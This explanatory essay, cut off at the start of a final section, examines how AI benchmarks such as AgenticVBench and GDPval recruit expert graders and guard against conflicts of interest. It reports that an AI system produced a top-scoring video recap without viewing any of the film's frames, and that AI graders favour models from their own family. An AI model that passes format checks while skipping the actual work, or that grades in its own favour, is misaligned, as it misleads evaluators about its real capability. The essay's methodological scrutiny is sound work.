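# Recruiting domain experts to evaluate AI, and the rule that experts do not grade their own work

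## What experts do in an AI evaluation and what the rule forbids

An AI evaluation tests what an AI system can do. It is usually a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that researchers can run on different systems. Many benchmarks consist of questions with known answers. Others require a finished piece of work, such as a video, a legal memo or a repaired computer program. This work is called the deliverable, whether a person or an AI system made it. The people who build these benchmarks often hire domain experts to help. Domain experts are working professionals hired for their knowledge of a field such as film editing, law or medicine, and they may know little about AI.

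Published procedures commonly include a rule that experts do not grade their own work. The rule covers less than it seems to, and the gaps are hard to see without knowing who does what in an evaluation.

### Work that a program can score

Computer code is the easy case because a program can grade it. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks, the engineer who writes a task also supplies a reference solution and an automatic grader. The engineer must then confirm that the reference solution scores 100% and the unmodified code scores 0%. After that, the grader can score any number of attempts. The project rejected three submitted tasks because their graders were weak, broken or based only on opinion.

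A program can check some film work too. *AgenticVBench* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of video post-production (the editing and finishing that follow a shoot), includes a task in which AI systems put shuffled clips back in order, and a program compares the answer with the original film. A trailer has no original to compare with. A program can confirm that the file plays, lasts 60 seconds and has sound, but it is much harder for a program to judge whether the trailer makes sense or gives away the ending.

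Cao and colleagues describe one attempt that shows how wide that gap can be. The task was to make a 60-second recap of a short film. The AI system pulled four clips from fixed points in the film, wrote a narration from the written instructions alone, and laid a synthetic voice over three computer-generated tones. The file had the right length, a voice-over, music and a title card, but the system had never looked at any of the film's frames. This was also the highest-scoring attempt in its group of tasks, so human grading doesn't always catch such failures either.

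Likewise, software can check that the cases cited in a legal opinion exist, but a lawyer has to judge whether the advice suits the client. Two competent lawyers may well advise differently.

Projects deal with this by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for scoring the deliverable. Each criterion is called a rubric item and is often a yes-or-no question. Cao and colleagues had their experts practise rewriting phrases like "good pacing" and "strong story arc" as checks that someone could make from the source film, the instructions and the submitted file. Such checks leave much less to judgement, but someone still has to watch the trailer and decide whether it meets them.

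### One brief, four roles

In an invented example, an eleven-minute film follows two sisters who inherit a ferry, and near the end viewers learn that the older one has already sold it. The brief is to make a 60-second trailer that keeps the sale secret.

The task author is the expert who writes this brief and, in many projects, the rubric. Here the author drafts rubric items such as "the trailer introduces both sisters", "the trailer does not reveal the sale" and "the dialogue is intelligible over the music".

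A reviewer checks the task and its rubric before anyone uses them. In *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark built from the work of many occupations, one reviewer must confirm that another member of the occupation could complete the task with the material provided. *OfficeTown* (2026), which covers eight professional domains, has reviewers judge the rubric separately from the task and look for valid solutions that differ from the expected one. In the ferry rubric, the first item could fail a good trailer that shows only the younger sister and holds the other back as a surprise. The reviewer sends the item back to the author to rewrite.

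Producers do the task themselves so that the project can compare AI work with human work. For example, two film editors, Mara and Theo, get the same film and brief as the AI system, and each cuts a trailer. The human baseline is the score that producers earn under the same grading as the AI system.

Graders score the deliverables. Before their scores count, they go through calibration, which is training and trial grading that gets them to apply the same standard. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, requires its experts to pass an exam in their field and then complete a trial task under the same instructions as the real work. For the ferry film, graders might score a few practice trailers and argue over whether a glimpse of a "sold" sign counts as revealing the sale.

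| Role | When | Sees | Does not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task author | At the start | The film | Any trailer |
| Reviewer | Before the project fixes the task | The film, brief and rubric | Any trailer |
| Producer | Once the task is fixed | The film and brief | The rubric, other trailers |
| Grader | Once all the trailers are in | The film, brief, rubric and numbered trailers | Who or what made each trailer |

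In practice, one person may hold several of these roles. Experienced editors with time to spare are scarce, so a project that has found twenty of them has reason to use them more than once. In AgenticVBench, the same recruitment process supplies the editors who make the human videos and the graders who score them, so a rule is needed to stop experts from grading their own work.

### The own-work rule and three reasons for it

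Under the own-work rule, nobody grades a deliverable they made. Cao and colleagues write, "Experts did not grade their own deliverables." For example, Mara may score Theo's trailer and the AI system's, but not her own.

The rule therefore mostly protects the human baseline. No expert made the AI system's trailer, so the rule lets any of them grade it. If Mara graded her own trailer generously, the human score would rise and the AI system would look further behind than it is.

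Three different things could go wrong when she grades herself, and they need different cures.

The most obvious reason for the rule is that an expert who grades their own work gains from a high score, perhaps through another contract, perhaps only in pride. A project can reduce the financial incentive through how it pays experts, but pride is harder to deal with. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a test of AI agents inside a simulated company, paid its experts a fixed rate regardless of how the models performed or how the reviews came out.

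Experts' familiarity with their own work can also distort their grading. Mara put in a long look across the deck because it shows that the older sister is hiding something, but someone who has not seen the film sees a woman looking at water. Mara is honest when she ticks "the trailer hints at a secret between the sisters", because she sees what she intended, and changing her pay would not alter that. Cao and colleagues guard against a related problem in the rubric by requiring that graders be able to answer each item without knowing what an author had in mind.

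The rule does the least about the last of the three, shared taste. Suppose Mara cuts fast because she thinks fast cutting is good. Her own trailer fits her taste exactly, but she would also reward any other trailer cut that way. The rule keeps her from grading her own trailer, but her preference can still affect how she grades everyone else's. Rewriting or dropping items that depend on taste, as AgenticVBench did, addresses the problem more directly. Calibration may also help, but it could spread one person's taste to the whole group. If the trainer likes fast cutting, the graders may learn to favor it too.

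### Older rules in accounting and peer review

Accountants have long had to consider this problem. In its international ethics code, the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA, 2025) defines a "self-review threat" as the danger that an accountant "will not appropriately evaluate the results of a previous judgment made", or of earlier work, when relying on it for a current job. IESBA's example is an accountant who does the feasibility study for a company purchase and later decides how to record the purchase in the books.

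The self-review threat is broader than the rule against experts grading their own work. It covers past judgements as well as finished products, and includes work by colleagues in the same firm. IESBA gives the example of technology built on the accountant's own expertise or judgement. An expert who checks an automated grader tuned on their own scores is in a similar position.

IESBA treats self-interest and familiarity as separate threats. In its code, "familiarity" means a long or close relationship with a client or employer that makes the accountant too sympathetic, whereas for Mara it means closeness to the work. The code's general remedy is also more flexible than a ban. The accountant asks whether a reasonable and informed outsider would find the threat acceptable. If not, the accountant must remove its cause, apply safeguards that reduce it, or decline the job.

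Academic journals come closer to the rule as AI evaluators state it. In its earlier guidelines, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and their peer reviewers, told reviewers to decline a manuscript if they had been involved with any of the work or its reporting. The later edition, *Ethical guidelines for peer reviewers* (2017), also excludes people who work at the same institution as an author, and recent mentors, mentees and close collaborators. Similarly, the *Main Track Handbook* (2026) of the machine learning conference NeurIPS lists doctoral advisers, family members and anyone who co-wrote a research article with the author in the past three years as having a conflict.

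The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) gives the most general definition of a conflict of interest. Under its *Disclosure of Financial and Non-Financial Relationships and Activities, and Conflicts of Interest*, a conflict exists when a secondary interest, such as money, may influence judgement about a primary one, such as the validity of research. Grading one's own work is the most obvious case, but the definition also counts rivalry and academic competition as secondary interests.

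### Conflicts that the rule's wording does not cover

The own-work rule still allows experts to grade their rivals. Mara may grade Theo's trailer, and if the project will hire whichever editor scores higher, she gains by marking him down. Even with no job at stake, she has spent days persuading herself that her own solution is right, which may bias her against his. COPE tells referees to decline to review a manuscript very similar to one they are preparing, and PLOS's *Competing interests for reviewers* points to a case in which a referee recommended rejecting a paper and then submitted one to the same journal.

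Other fields tolerate some rivalry, though. NeurIPS lets people review papers while their own submissions are under consideration, presumably because they are the people who know the subject. An evaluation with a small pool of editors faces much the same constraint.

Experts may also see the AI system as competition for their work. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a benchmark for automated video editing has labour-market implications for the jobs their experts hold. An editor might mark the system harshly to protect those jobs, perhaps without noticing. Like generous self-grading, this would widen the measured gap between people and AI.

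The own-work rule does not apply when the task author grades, because the author made no trailer. But the author knows what each rubric item was supposed to mean, and may score by that meaning when the item as written requires a different answer. IESBA's self-review threat fits this case much better. There is still a good argument for letting the author grade, since nobody understands an item better than the person who wrote it, and a grader who misreads the item adds an error. A project could keep most of the benefit by having the author answer questions during calibration but not score.

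Task authors may help approve their own tasks, and an author who is paid per accepted task has a reason to overlook a flaw. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), whose tasks come from professionals' own work, randomly assigns two reviewers to each task and admits it only if both accept. In AgenticVBench, the author joins the expert review alongside an independent reviewer. WorkWorlds more broadly bans experts from reviewing their own work, and it brought in separate experts to audit the grader.

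The last gap is that the rule doesn't cover who employs or pays the grader. An employee of the company whose video model is being tested could grade trailers they had no part in making and still have a stake in the result. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, ask developers to disclose graders' institutional affiliations. Their example wording also states that the graders were paid but have no ongoing conflicts of interest.

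An automated grader, an AI model that scores deliverables in place of a person, can have a similar connection. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that such graders recognise models from their own family and score them more favourably. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark for AI coding agents, the grader came from the developer of two of the models it scored. Both finished below the top three, so favouritism did not decide which models led the ranking, but it could still have raised the two above lower-ranked models.

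### Blinding and independence

Blinding means hiding from graders who or what made a deliverable. It limits what graders know but doesn't make them independent, because independence depends on what they have done and stand to gain. People sometimes treat blinding as a substitute for independence.

If the project gives Mara her own trailer labelled only "number 14", she will recognise it within seconds because she chose every shot. Blinding therefore cannot enforce the own-work rule. Someone at the project has to keep a list of who made what and make sure never to give Mara her own trailer.

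A grader with no connection to anyone involved may also recognize the machine's trailer. The recap with the synthetic voice and the three tones would have been easy to pick out. A project can remove names and file data, but it cannot remove the voice without changing the deliverable. Once graders know which trailer is the machine's, their opinion of AI can affect the score.

Referees can also recognize who wrote an anonymous manuscript. COPE asks referees who suspect they know the author's identity to tell the journal if that raises a conflict of interest. NeurIPS tells reviewers not to search for versions of a paper that name its authors, but does not count finding one by accident as a conflict of interest.

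An evaluation could test its blinding by asking graders, after they score a trailer, to guess whether a person or a machine made it. Guesses much better than chance would mean that graders could tell the difference despite the blinding. McCaslin and colleagues want every report on human-graded tests to state whether the grading was blind. In their sample text, graders did not know whether a model or a human had written each answer. Graders blinded only in this way might still know which colleague wrote the human answers.

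## AgenticVBench: one film-editing benchmark's procedure in full

AgenticVBench combines these roles and rules in a single project. Cao and colleagues released it from Philo Labs in May 2026, and they describe how they chose their experts, wrote their rubrics and measured human editors. The benchmark has 100 video post-production tasks, each of which would take an expert between half an hour and a week. People grade only about a third of the tasks, so the rule against experts grading their own work hardly matters for the rest.

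### Where people grade and where programs do

The tasks come in four families. In the 18 Assembly tasks, the AI system gets a storyboard, which is a plan of the shots a film needs, and fills it from a shuffled pool of clips. Each of the 18 Repair tasks supplies a damaged video to fix. In the 28 Sequencing tasks, the system puts shuffled clips back in order. In the 36 Repurpose tasks, it cuts much longer footage into a short piece such as a trailer or recap.

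Programs score Assembly, Repair and Sequencing. The Sequencing formula is

score = (1 − ND) × LIS × ADJ

ND, or normalized distance, is the clips' total distance from their correct positions, as a share of the maximum possible. LIS, or longest increasing subsequence, is the share of clips in the largest group that is in the correct relative order. ADJ, or adjacent cut fidelity, is the share of neighbouring pairs in the answer that also follow each other directly in the original. If an editor orders nine clips and swaps only the fifth and sixth, 1 − ND is 0.95, LIS is 8/9 and ADJ is 5/8, so this one swap lowers the score from 1 to about 0.53.

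For a Repair defect in a known stretch of video, the program scores the result from 0 (no better than the broken file) to 1 (as good as the undamaged original). The damaged stretch counts for 90% of the score, and leaving the rest unchanged counts for 10%. A system that returns the broken file as is gets zero.

Assembly scores correct for lucky guesses. *VIVID* (2026), a later paper on AI video editing that uses the benchmark, gives the formula as (r − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k), where r is the share of slots with the right clip and 1/k is the chance of picking the right clip at random. With four clips to choose from, a system that gets half the slots right scores about 0.33.

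Mara could run any of these programs on her own work and get the same score as anyone else. The own-work rule therefore matters only in Repurpose, where programs check the file format but people answer yes-or-no rubric items about the picture, narrative and sound.

### Twenty experts from about fifty candidates

Cao and colleagues screened about 50 candidates and accepted 20. They reviewed each candidate's portfolio, held a short video interview and set a calibration exercise. Candidates had to show sustained responsibility for video production, not just casual editing experience. The team preferred people who could explain particular editing decisions from their own work and turn a broad creative aim into requirements that someone could check in a finished file.

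The project most often rejected candidates for too little relevant experience, or for a portfolio that was weak or unverifiable. It also rejected candidates who had had little say in post-production decisions, did not know professional editing software, could not complete the calibration exercise, or did not fit any of the four kinds of workplace it wanted to cover.

An excellent editor could fail that exercise, because writing a rubric requires explaining a cut so that a stranger can judge it, which is a different skill from knowing by feel when to cut.

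| Main workplace | Experts | Average years of experience | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional film studios | 4 | 8 | Commercials, short films and music videos |
| AI film studios | 4 | 6 | AI image and video models in film-making |
| Independent creators | 3 | 10 | Social media production from start to finish |
| Video AI companies | 9 | 4 | AI video agents and how they fail |

The 20 experts average about six years of experience. The nine from video AI companies average four years, and the other eleven average nearly eight. If AI film studios count too, 13 of the 20 came from workplaces built around AI.

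Cao and colleagues wanted the panel to know about AI as well as film. They required the AI-focused candidates to know generative video tools or video agents, so that these experts could identify realistic failures. This makes some sense, because an editor who has never watched an AI agent work may not think to check whether it looked at the footage.

But people who know where video agents fail may also write tasks around those failures, and then low AI scores partly reflect the choice of tasks. Employees of video AI companies also have a commercial interest in how such systems perform, though it's hard to say which result they would prefer. Someone who sells an editing agent may want rival models to do badly, or may want customers to believe that AI can edit. Cao and colleagues withhold the experts' identities and list employers only by type, so readers can't check whether any of those companies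 competes with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose models the benchmark tests.

Philo Labs has its own stake in the results. ameddserM (2026) shared the text of the project's website in *The first benchmark to test AI agent's video editing capability*. According to the website, training AI by rewarding checkable answers works in maths and code because people had already built the checks over centuries. Creative fields, on this view, still have to build theirs, and the website presents AgenticVBench as an example of that work. A wide gap between people and AI fits this argument well, which is a reason to look closely at the parts of the procedure that rest on human judgement, though it doesn't show that anyone adjusted the scores.

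### Turning "good pacing" into a yes-or-no question

After acceptance, the experts completed a calibration module before contributing to the benchmark. They inspected sample footage, wrote short briefs, marked ambiguous requirements and practised rewriting vague criteria. The module gave them a shared vocabulary and helped the project decide who should do what. As described, the module trained them more in writing tasks and criteria than in scoring videos.

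"Good pacing" was one of the vague criteria. For the invented ferry trailer, an author might replace it with these items:

- The ferry appears within the first ten seconds.
- No shot lasts longer than eight seconds.
- Every line of dialogue finishes before the trailer cuts to another scene.

The new items are easier to apply than "good pacing" because a grader can answer all of them with a stopwatch, and two graders should rarely differ. But they measure something slightly different. A trailer could pass every item and still drag, and a very good one could fail by holding on the empty dock for nine seconds.

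In the real project, experts first wrote the brief and listed the criteria they would use in an ordinary production review. They and the project team then split those criteria into single checks and wrote down what evidence would settle each one. Every check had to have four properties, which the ferry film can illustrate.

| Required property | Draft item that lacks it | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
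| It follows from the brief | "No shot lasts longer than eight seconds", when the brief sets no such limit | Put the limit in the brief or drop the item |
| Graders can observe it in the source and the submitted files | "The editor watched the whole film" | "The trailer includes footage from the second half of the film" |
| It has a yes-or-no answer, or a program can check it | "How clear is the dialogue?" | "A listener can make out every line of dialogue" |
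| It does not depend on what the author privately meant | "The look across the deck hints at the secret" | "The older sister avoids a question about the ferry" |

Each rubric item must be something graders can observe, and a video file doesn't record whether its maker watched the film. Graders therefore couldn't directly check whether the AI system that made a recap without looking at a single frame had watched it. A rubric can catch that kind of failure only through its effects, such as narration that doesn't match the pictures.

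Cao and colleagues then assigned the experts whose background best matched the subject to write the Repurpose briefs and rubrics. Others reviewed tasks, graded deliverables or checked the scoring programs.

### Four reviews before the project accepted a task

Each task went through four reviews. In the authoring review, the project checked that the task was realistic, clear and possible to finish with the tools and time allowed. The asset review covered the files, including whether the videos would play, where they came from, what their licences allowed and whether the prompt leaked anything it shouldn't. Independent reviewers then looked for ambiguity, judged the difficulty and checked that graders could observe whether each rubric criterion was met.

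In the last step, a scoring review, reviewers ran the scoring programs on correct submissions, malformed ones, and adversarial ones made to earn undeserved scores. They also tried the Repurpose rubrics on calibration examples. When graders often disagreed about a rubric item, the project split it into smaller checks, rewrote it to require clearer evidence, or removed it. An earlier draft had 38 Repurpose tasks, two more than the final version.

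Cao and colleagues mention adversarial submissions only for the programs. An AI system made the top-scoring recap in eight minutes for about 20 cents without looking at the film, which suggests that the rubrics needed adversarial testing too. Reviewers might have found items that were too easy to pass if they had tried each rubric on a video that met the format but ignored the film. Cao and colleagues list robustness to "shallow or format-only solutions" among their topics for future work.

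Including the task author in the expert review saves time, because the author can explain what an item means and fix it on the spot. But the reviewer may accept the author's explanation without anyone adding it to the rubric, which leaves later graders with the same ambiguity and no author to ask. It would be safer for the independent reviewer to write down their objections before talking to the author.

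### Where the own-work rule appears

Cao and colleagues state twice that experts may not grade their own work. They apply the rule to the experts' deliverables at the end of their account of role assignment. In their account of the human baseline, they apply it to the outputs of the editors who completed the tasks.

These two accounts are hard to reconcile. In the account of role assignment, the graders belong to the pool of 20 experts, and none of the four workplaces in the expert table is a university. In the account of the baseline, the project recruited the graders and the editors through one process, and the editors came from university film programmes. Most of the editors were undergraduate or graduate students of cinematography, directing or editing. Perhaps some of the graders were film students too, or perhaps the project recruited students and professionals in one broad effort and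 sorted them afterwards.

The rule protects the human score only if some people both edited videos and graded them. If the 20 experts did all the grading and students made all the human videos, no one could have graded their own video, and the rule would have had no effect on the score. It might still matter if "deliverables" included the briefs and rubrics that experts wrote, but Cao and colleagues do not define the word that way.

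In that case the rule may protect too little, because it still lets editors grade their rivals. Three editors completed each baseline task, so Mara could score the other two trailers, which people on her own course may have made. The project could have barred editors from grading any task they had edited. That would exclude up to three graders per task, and a small pool might not be able to spare them.

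Editors did not see one another's submissions, or any AI output, before they finished. This kept their work independent, but blinding the graders is a separate safeguard, and Cao and colleagues don't mention it in their accounts of recruitment, the baseline or grader agreement. They also don't give the number of graders per item in those accounts, but they combine results "across graders", so there must have been more than one.

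Both omissions make the Repurpose scores harder to interpret. One severe grader can change the result if each item has two graders, but not if it has seven, because the others would outvote them. Without blinding, the graders' opinions of AI may also have affected the scores.

### How the project measured human editors

Human editing is slow and expensive, so the editors worked on a sample of the 100 tasks. The sample covered all four families and kept the benchmark's mix of difficulty and media types, which prevented easy tasks from inflating the human score.

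The editors got the same footage, brief and required files as the AI systems. The project converted the machine-readable instructions into a PDF and gave the folders names a person could follow. Editors could use ordinary editing and audio software. They could not use AI agents or see hidden answers, and they could add AI-generated footage only if the brief allowed it.

The scores, however, compare people and AI systems that had different amounts of time. The project stopped each AI run after 30 minutes. Cao and colleagues mention no time limit for the editors in their account of the baseline, and some of the tasks represent a week of expert work. A shared limit would not have been fair either, because an AI system can do far more than a person in half an hour.

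For each task, the project took the median of the three editors' scores, then averaged these medians within each family. The median keeps one careless editor from dragging down the human score. For the AI systems, at least in Repair, the project instead averaged three runs per task.

That difference can favour the human side. Suppose two editors score 0.9 and the third exports the wrong kind of file and scores zero. The human score is the median, 0.9, while an AI system with the same three results would get the average, 0.6. If two of the three editors failed, the median would lower the human score instead, but the human scores are so high that this probably happened rarely. Averages for the human editors would show how much the choice mattered.

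### Students or experts

The human scores in AgenticVBench belong mainly to film students. Cao and colleagues call them "human expert performance" in their abstract, and the website that ameddserM shared labels them "Human experts". A reader would naturally attribute them to the 20 industry professionals, who have an average of six years' experience.

Cao and colleagues are more careful in their detailed account of the baseline, which they describe as the performance of trained human editors under matched conditions. They warn that it is not the best a professional studio could achieve with unlimited time and tools.

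Working professionals would probably do at least as well as the students, so the true gap between experts and AI may be wider than the published one. It can't be much wider in Repurpose, though, because the student editors already scored 95% there. A score that high may also mean that the rubric can't distinguish a competent student trailer from an outstanding professional one, which would not be surprising, since the project had removed the items that depended on taste.

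### The scores in May 2026

The best AI result in May 2026 came from OpenAI's model GPT-5.5 running in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. A harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. The website text that ameddserM shared gives these scores:

| Task family | Who or what scores it | Human editors | GPT-5.5 with Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repurpose | People, after format checks | 95% | 30% |
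| Sequencing | Program | 90% | 26% |
| Repair | Program | 88% | 30% |
| Assembly | Program | 81% | 38% |
| Average | | 88.5% | 31.0% |

The AI average has a margin of 4.0 points either way. The harness made a large difference to scores. In Assembly, GPT-5.5 scored 38% with Codex and 18% with OpenClaw.

Leaving out Repurpose, which has the widest gap and is the family that people grade, hardly changes the result. Across the other three families, the human editors average about 86% and GPT-5.5 with Codex about 31%. Programs produced those scores, so generous grading of human work or hostility to AI can't explain the difference. The choice of tasks and the use of medians might explain some of it.

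The own-work rule therefore protects the claim that human editors reach 95% on open-ended work such as trailers, which is much narrower than the benchmark's main finding.

### What the agreement figures measure

To show that the Repurpose rubrics give consistent results, Cao and colleagues report that judgements on the 36 accepted tasks matched 96.9% of the time for items about the picture, 96.4% for narrative and 98.2% for sound.

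It isn't clear whether the figures compare experts with each other or an automated grader with people. Their heading, "Inter-expert agreement", suggests the first. But the text beneath it is largely about an automated grader that the project tuned on human scores, and the caption describes the figures as agreement "after grader calibration". Elsewhere, Cao and colleagues say they report both how far human graders agreed before settling their differences and how often the automated grader matched human answers held back from its tuning.

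If two people usually give the same answer, the rubric items are clear enough to apply consistently, and the human grading behind the May scores looks more reliable. Other researchers have some reason to use the automated grader instead of human graders if it usually matches them, but that match alone would not show how much the people had differed before the project combined their answers.

On either interpretation, the figures date from after the project had revised, split or removed the items with low agreement. Suppose a rubric has twenty items. Graders agree 98% of the time on fifteen and 70% on the other five, so overall agreement is 91%. If the project deletes those five, agreement rises to 98% even though no grader has changed a grade.

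Removing unclear items is a sensible way to build a test, and the final rubric is the one that matters. But the reported agreement covers only the items that were kept, and it can be high partly because nearly all the answers are the same. It is also probably slightly inflated if the project used the same answers to choose the items and to measure agreement, since some items look clear only because the graders happened to agree that time. Having new graders score new videos would avoid this.

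The items that failed may also have been the interesting ones. Experts can easily agree on whether a trailer has a title card, but they are more likely to disagree on whether it makes anyone want to see the film, which is what a trailer is for. Cao and colleagues seem to consider this an open question, since they name rubric sensitivity and inter-rater agreement as subjects for further study.

### When an automated grader takes over

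Twenty pairings of model and harness each tried 36 Repurpose tasks three times, which left 2,160 attempts for people to grade, and every new model adds more. Cao and colleagues tuned their automated grader so that others could use the benchmark without hiring a new panel. They write that their own leaderboard still relies on human experts for Repurpose, although they list the scoring method for that family as "human / VLM". A VLM, or vision-language model, can take in images as well as text.

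Later users have made the switch. *Crayotter* (August 2026), which presents a small AI model trained for video editing, reported newer scores on the benchmark and names Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judges. The small model averaged 15.7% overall and 23.0% on Repurpose, ahead of several much larger open models.

These results are not exactly comparable with the May leaderboard. The 15.7% score gives more weight to families with more tasks, while the website's averages count all four families equally. By the website's method, the new model would score 15.0%. The change of grader is harder to correct for. People graded the human videos that scored 95%, but AI models judged the newer entries, so the two sets of Repurpose scores are comparable only if those models apply the rubric as people do. The agreement figures would be evidence of this if they compared people with an automated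 grader that used the same models, but it is unclear whether they did.

The switch also brings back the problem that the own-work rule was meant to solve. *Crayotter* compares its own model on Repurpose with other systems, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is also one of the two judges. If Gemini scored its own videos, it graded its own work, which Cao and colleagues did not allow their human editors to do. A project with two judges could have each skip its own work. But then one judge would score those videos while two scored the rest, and any difference in strictness between the judges would affect the ranking.

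## How other benchmarks recruit experts and divide their work

AgenticVBench recruited its video editors and graders through one process and barred editors from grading their own work. This is inexpensive because the project needs only one group of people and a list of who made what. Other projects hire a second group of experts just to grade, or bring in judges with no connection to the project. These approaches remove some conflicts of interest, but they usually cost more, and the judges may know less about the subject.

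### Separate graders for 44 occupations

OpenAI took the second approach in *GDPval*, whose tasks come from 44 occupations, including nursing, law, journalism and industrial engineering. The full benchmark has 1,320 tasks. Experts graded AI work on the 220 that OpenAI has released publicly.

To contribute, experts needed at least four years in their occupation and a résumé that showed recognition, promotion and management responsibility. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI selected fewer than 10% of applicants to write tasks. The experts averaged 14 years of experience, compared with about six years for the AgenticVBench panel. Each occupation had at least five experts.

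The experience requirement is better evidence of the human standard in this benchmark than a low acceptance rate, which depends on who applies. An AI system that matches these people has matched successful senior professionals, who are probably better than the average worker in the same job. In AgenticVBench, by contrast, most of the people who set the human standard were film students.

Each GDPval task consists of a request and a finished deliverable, based on work the expert had done. The task author is therefore also the producer. If the ferry film were a GDPval task, Mara would write the brief and submit a trailer she had cut for a client.

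This keeps the tasks close to real work, but it gives the human deliverable an advantage. Mara knows exactly what her brief means, and she may have written it with her finished trailer in mind. An AI system has to work from the words alone. OpenAI checks that another member of the occupation could do the task. That check catches missing information, but it is less likely to catch a brief that subtly favours one good solution over another.

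Every task received at least three human reviews, and five on average. OpenAI's models first screened each submission for problems such as missing files or a job that would take only five minutes, though the experts could ignore this feedback. A generalist then checked the task against the project's requirements, a reviewer from the same occupation judged whether it was realistic, and a third reviewer worked with the expert who wrote it until it was good enough. If these reviewers also commented on the expert's deliverable, it went through several rounds of feedback before anyone compared it with an AI system's attempt.

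Most of the reviewers were task authors whom OpenAI had promoted. Its researchers read every task themselves at first, then trained the people who consistently wrote good tasks to review other people's tasks. The best reviewers became lead reviewers, who found and mentored more reviewers. The researchers kept checking tasks that reviewers had approved.

Promoting task writers to reviewers is sensible because a record of good tasks is better evidence than a résumé. But like calibration, it can spread one group's preferences, and the researchers' checks might not correct this because the researchers chose the first reviewers.

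OpenAI recruited additional experts from the relevant occupations to do the grading. Each grader saw the request, the reference files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked the deliverables and explained the ranking in writing. OpenAI ran each model three times on each task and had three people grade each attempt, which gave nine comparisons for each model on each task.

If the graders really were a separate group, none of them compared their own deliverable with a machine's, and OpenAI didn't need an own-work rule. Unlike that rule, separate recruitment also addresses rivalry, because graders who never submitted a deliverable have no competing version to defend.

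But the graders still belonged to the occupations that AI might affect, and they worked for OpenAI, whose models were in the comparison. The second problem is somewhat less worrying because the highest-scoring model was Claude Opus 4.1, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Graders judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be at least as good as the human ones.

It is less clear how carefully OpenAI screened the graders, because it does not describe their selection separately. The 10% figure describes people who wrote tasks. The interview and quiz were conditions for taking part in the project, so they probably applied to graders too.

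### What graders could see, and how often they agreed

OpenAI acknowledges that its blinding was imperfect. It removed model names from the filenames but left the style and content unchanged, and some models had recognisable habits. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. Like the synthetic voice in the film recap, these habits could show graders which deliverable came from a machine.

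OpenAI measured agreement between two graders with this formula:

agreement = 1 − |H₁ − H₂|

H₁ and H₂ are the two graders' verdicts on the same comparison. A verdict is 1 if the grader preferred the AI system's deliverable, 0 if they preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement is 1 when the verdicts are identical, 0 when they are opposite, and 0.5 when one grader calls a tie and the other picks a winner.

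On average, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time by this measure, and OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time. The grader did worse on the stronger OpenAI models.

Two people picking winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so the experts got less than halfway from chance to perfect agreement. This doesn't necessarily mean they graded badly, because they could consider structure, style and relevance as well as accuracy, and good professionals may weigh these differently. AgenticVBench reported agreement above 96%, but on narrow yes-or-no items that remained after a round of deletions.

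A coin toss is also too low a baseline when one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o, one of the weaker models, beat the human deliverable in about one comparison in eight. If two graders ignored the work and each picked GPT-4o at random one time in eight, they would still agree 78% of the time, because both would usually pick the human. OpenAI found the highest agreement on the weaker models. It says this is because their work is easier to tell from a person's and because graders seldom prefer it. The second reason would raise agreement even among careless graders.

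In another check, OpenAI took tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to the human expert and asked other experts how bad each failure was. In about 23% of the ratings, the new expert thought GPT-5's version was better. One verdict is therefore weak evidence about a task. The overall win rates are more reliable because they combine hundreds of comparisons, but averaging won't remove a preference that most graders share.

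### One pool, with exclusions task by task

*EVOCOWORK* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) relied partly on a single pool of people and excluded them from particular tasks. It has 240 office tasks, adapted from public benchmarks and divided equally between presentations, documents, spreadsheets and jobs that combine several kinds of file. An AI agent proposed the requirements and a reference solution for each task, and a person checked them.

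Programs produce most of the scores, and an AI model judges appearance where layout matters. Some people reviewed the tasks, and others checked the automated scores. The team used a different kind of separation for each of these two jobs.

A panel of three reviewed each of the four groups of tasks. Each panellist was either an author of the paper or a contributor who had prepared tasks in a different group. The panels had a version of the own-work rule that covered tasks instead of deliverables: "nobody reviews a task they adapted themselves."

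The panels reviewed 96 of the 240 tasks. Two panelists judged each task independently, and the third decided when they disagreed, which happened four times. The panels passed 84 tasks, flagged 10 and rejected two. Of the 12 tasks flagged or rejected, seven had ambiguous instructions and five had reference answers that missed a stated requirement. The team then fixed all 12.

A person had already checked each of these tasks once, so a second reviewer was clearly useful. It is harder to say how much it helped to exclude the original adapters, because Liu and colleagues did not ask them to review their own tasks for comparison. The adapters might have caught some of the faults on a second reading, though probably fewer of the ambiguous instructions.

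The review also left 144 tasks unread. If one in eight of those had similar faults, about 18 faulty tasks would remain. This estimate is rough because the sample had equal numbers of tasks from each difficulty level, and the full benchmark does not.

Barring people from reviewing their own tasks stops them from approving their own mistakes, but it doesn't make the reviewers independent of the project. Suppose Mara and Theo both write tasks for a benchmark and review each other's. Each has a reason to be lenient, because the other will be reviewing their work, and both want the project to finish on time. They may also share assumptions about what a good task looks like.

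If one member of a three-person panel adapted a task, the other two must review it, and nobody impartial is left to settle a disagreement between them. A project could avoid this by borrowing a fourth person from another panel.

Liu and colleagues were stricter when they checked the automated scores. Their raters had professional experience in the relevant office software, and none had adapted the sampled tasks, built the programs that scored them or taken part in the task review. A reviewer who has approved a rubric has some reason to conclude that it works, which is close to what accountants call a self-review threat.

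These raters first scored eight practice outputs and discussed the wording of the rubrics, and the team discarded the practice scores. The raters then judged 240 real outputs, two people to each, without knowing which AI system had made them or what score the program had given. The audit was supposed to show whether people would reach a similar score by themselves, and seeing the program's score might well have moved their own scores toward it.

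### Judges from outside the project

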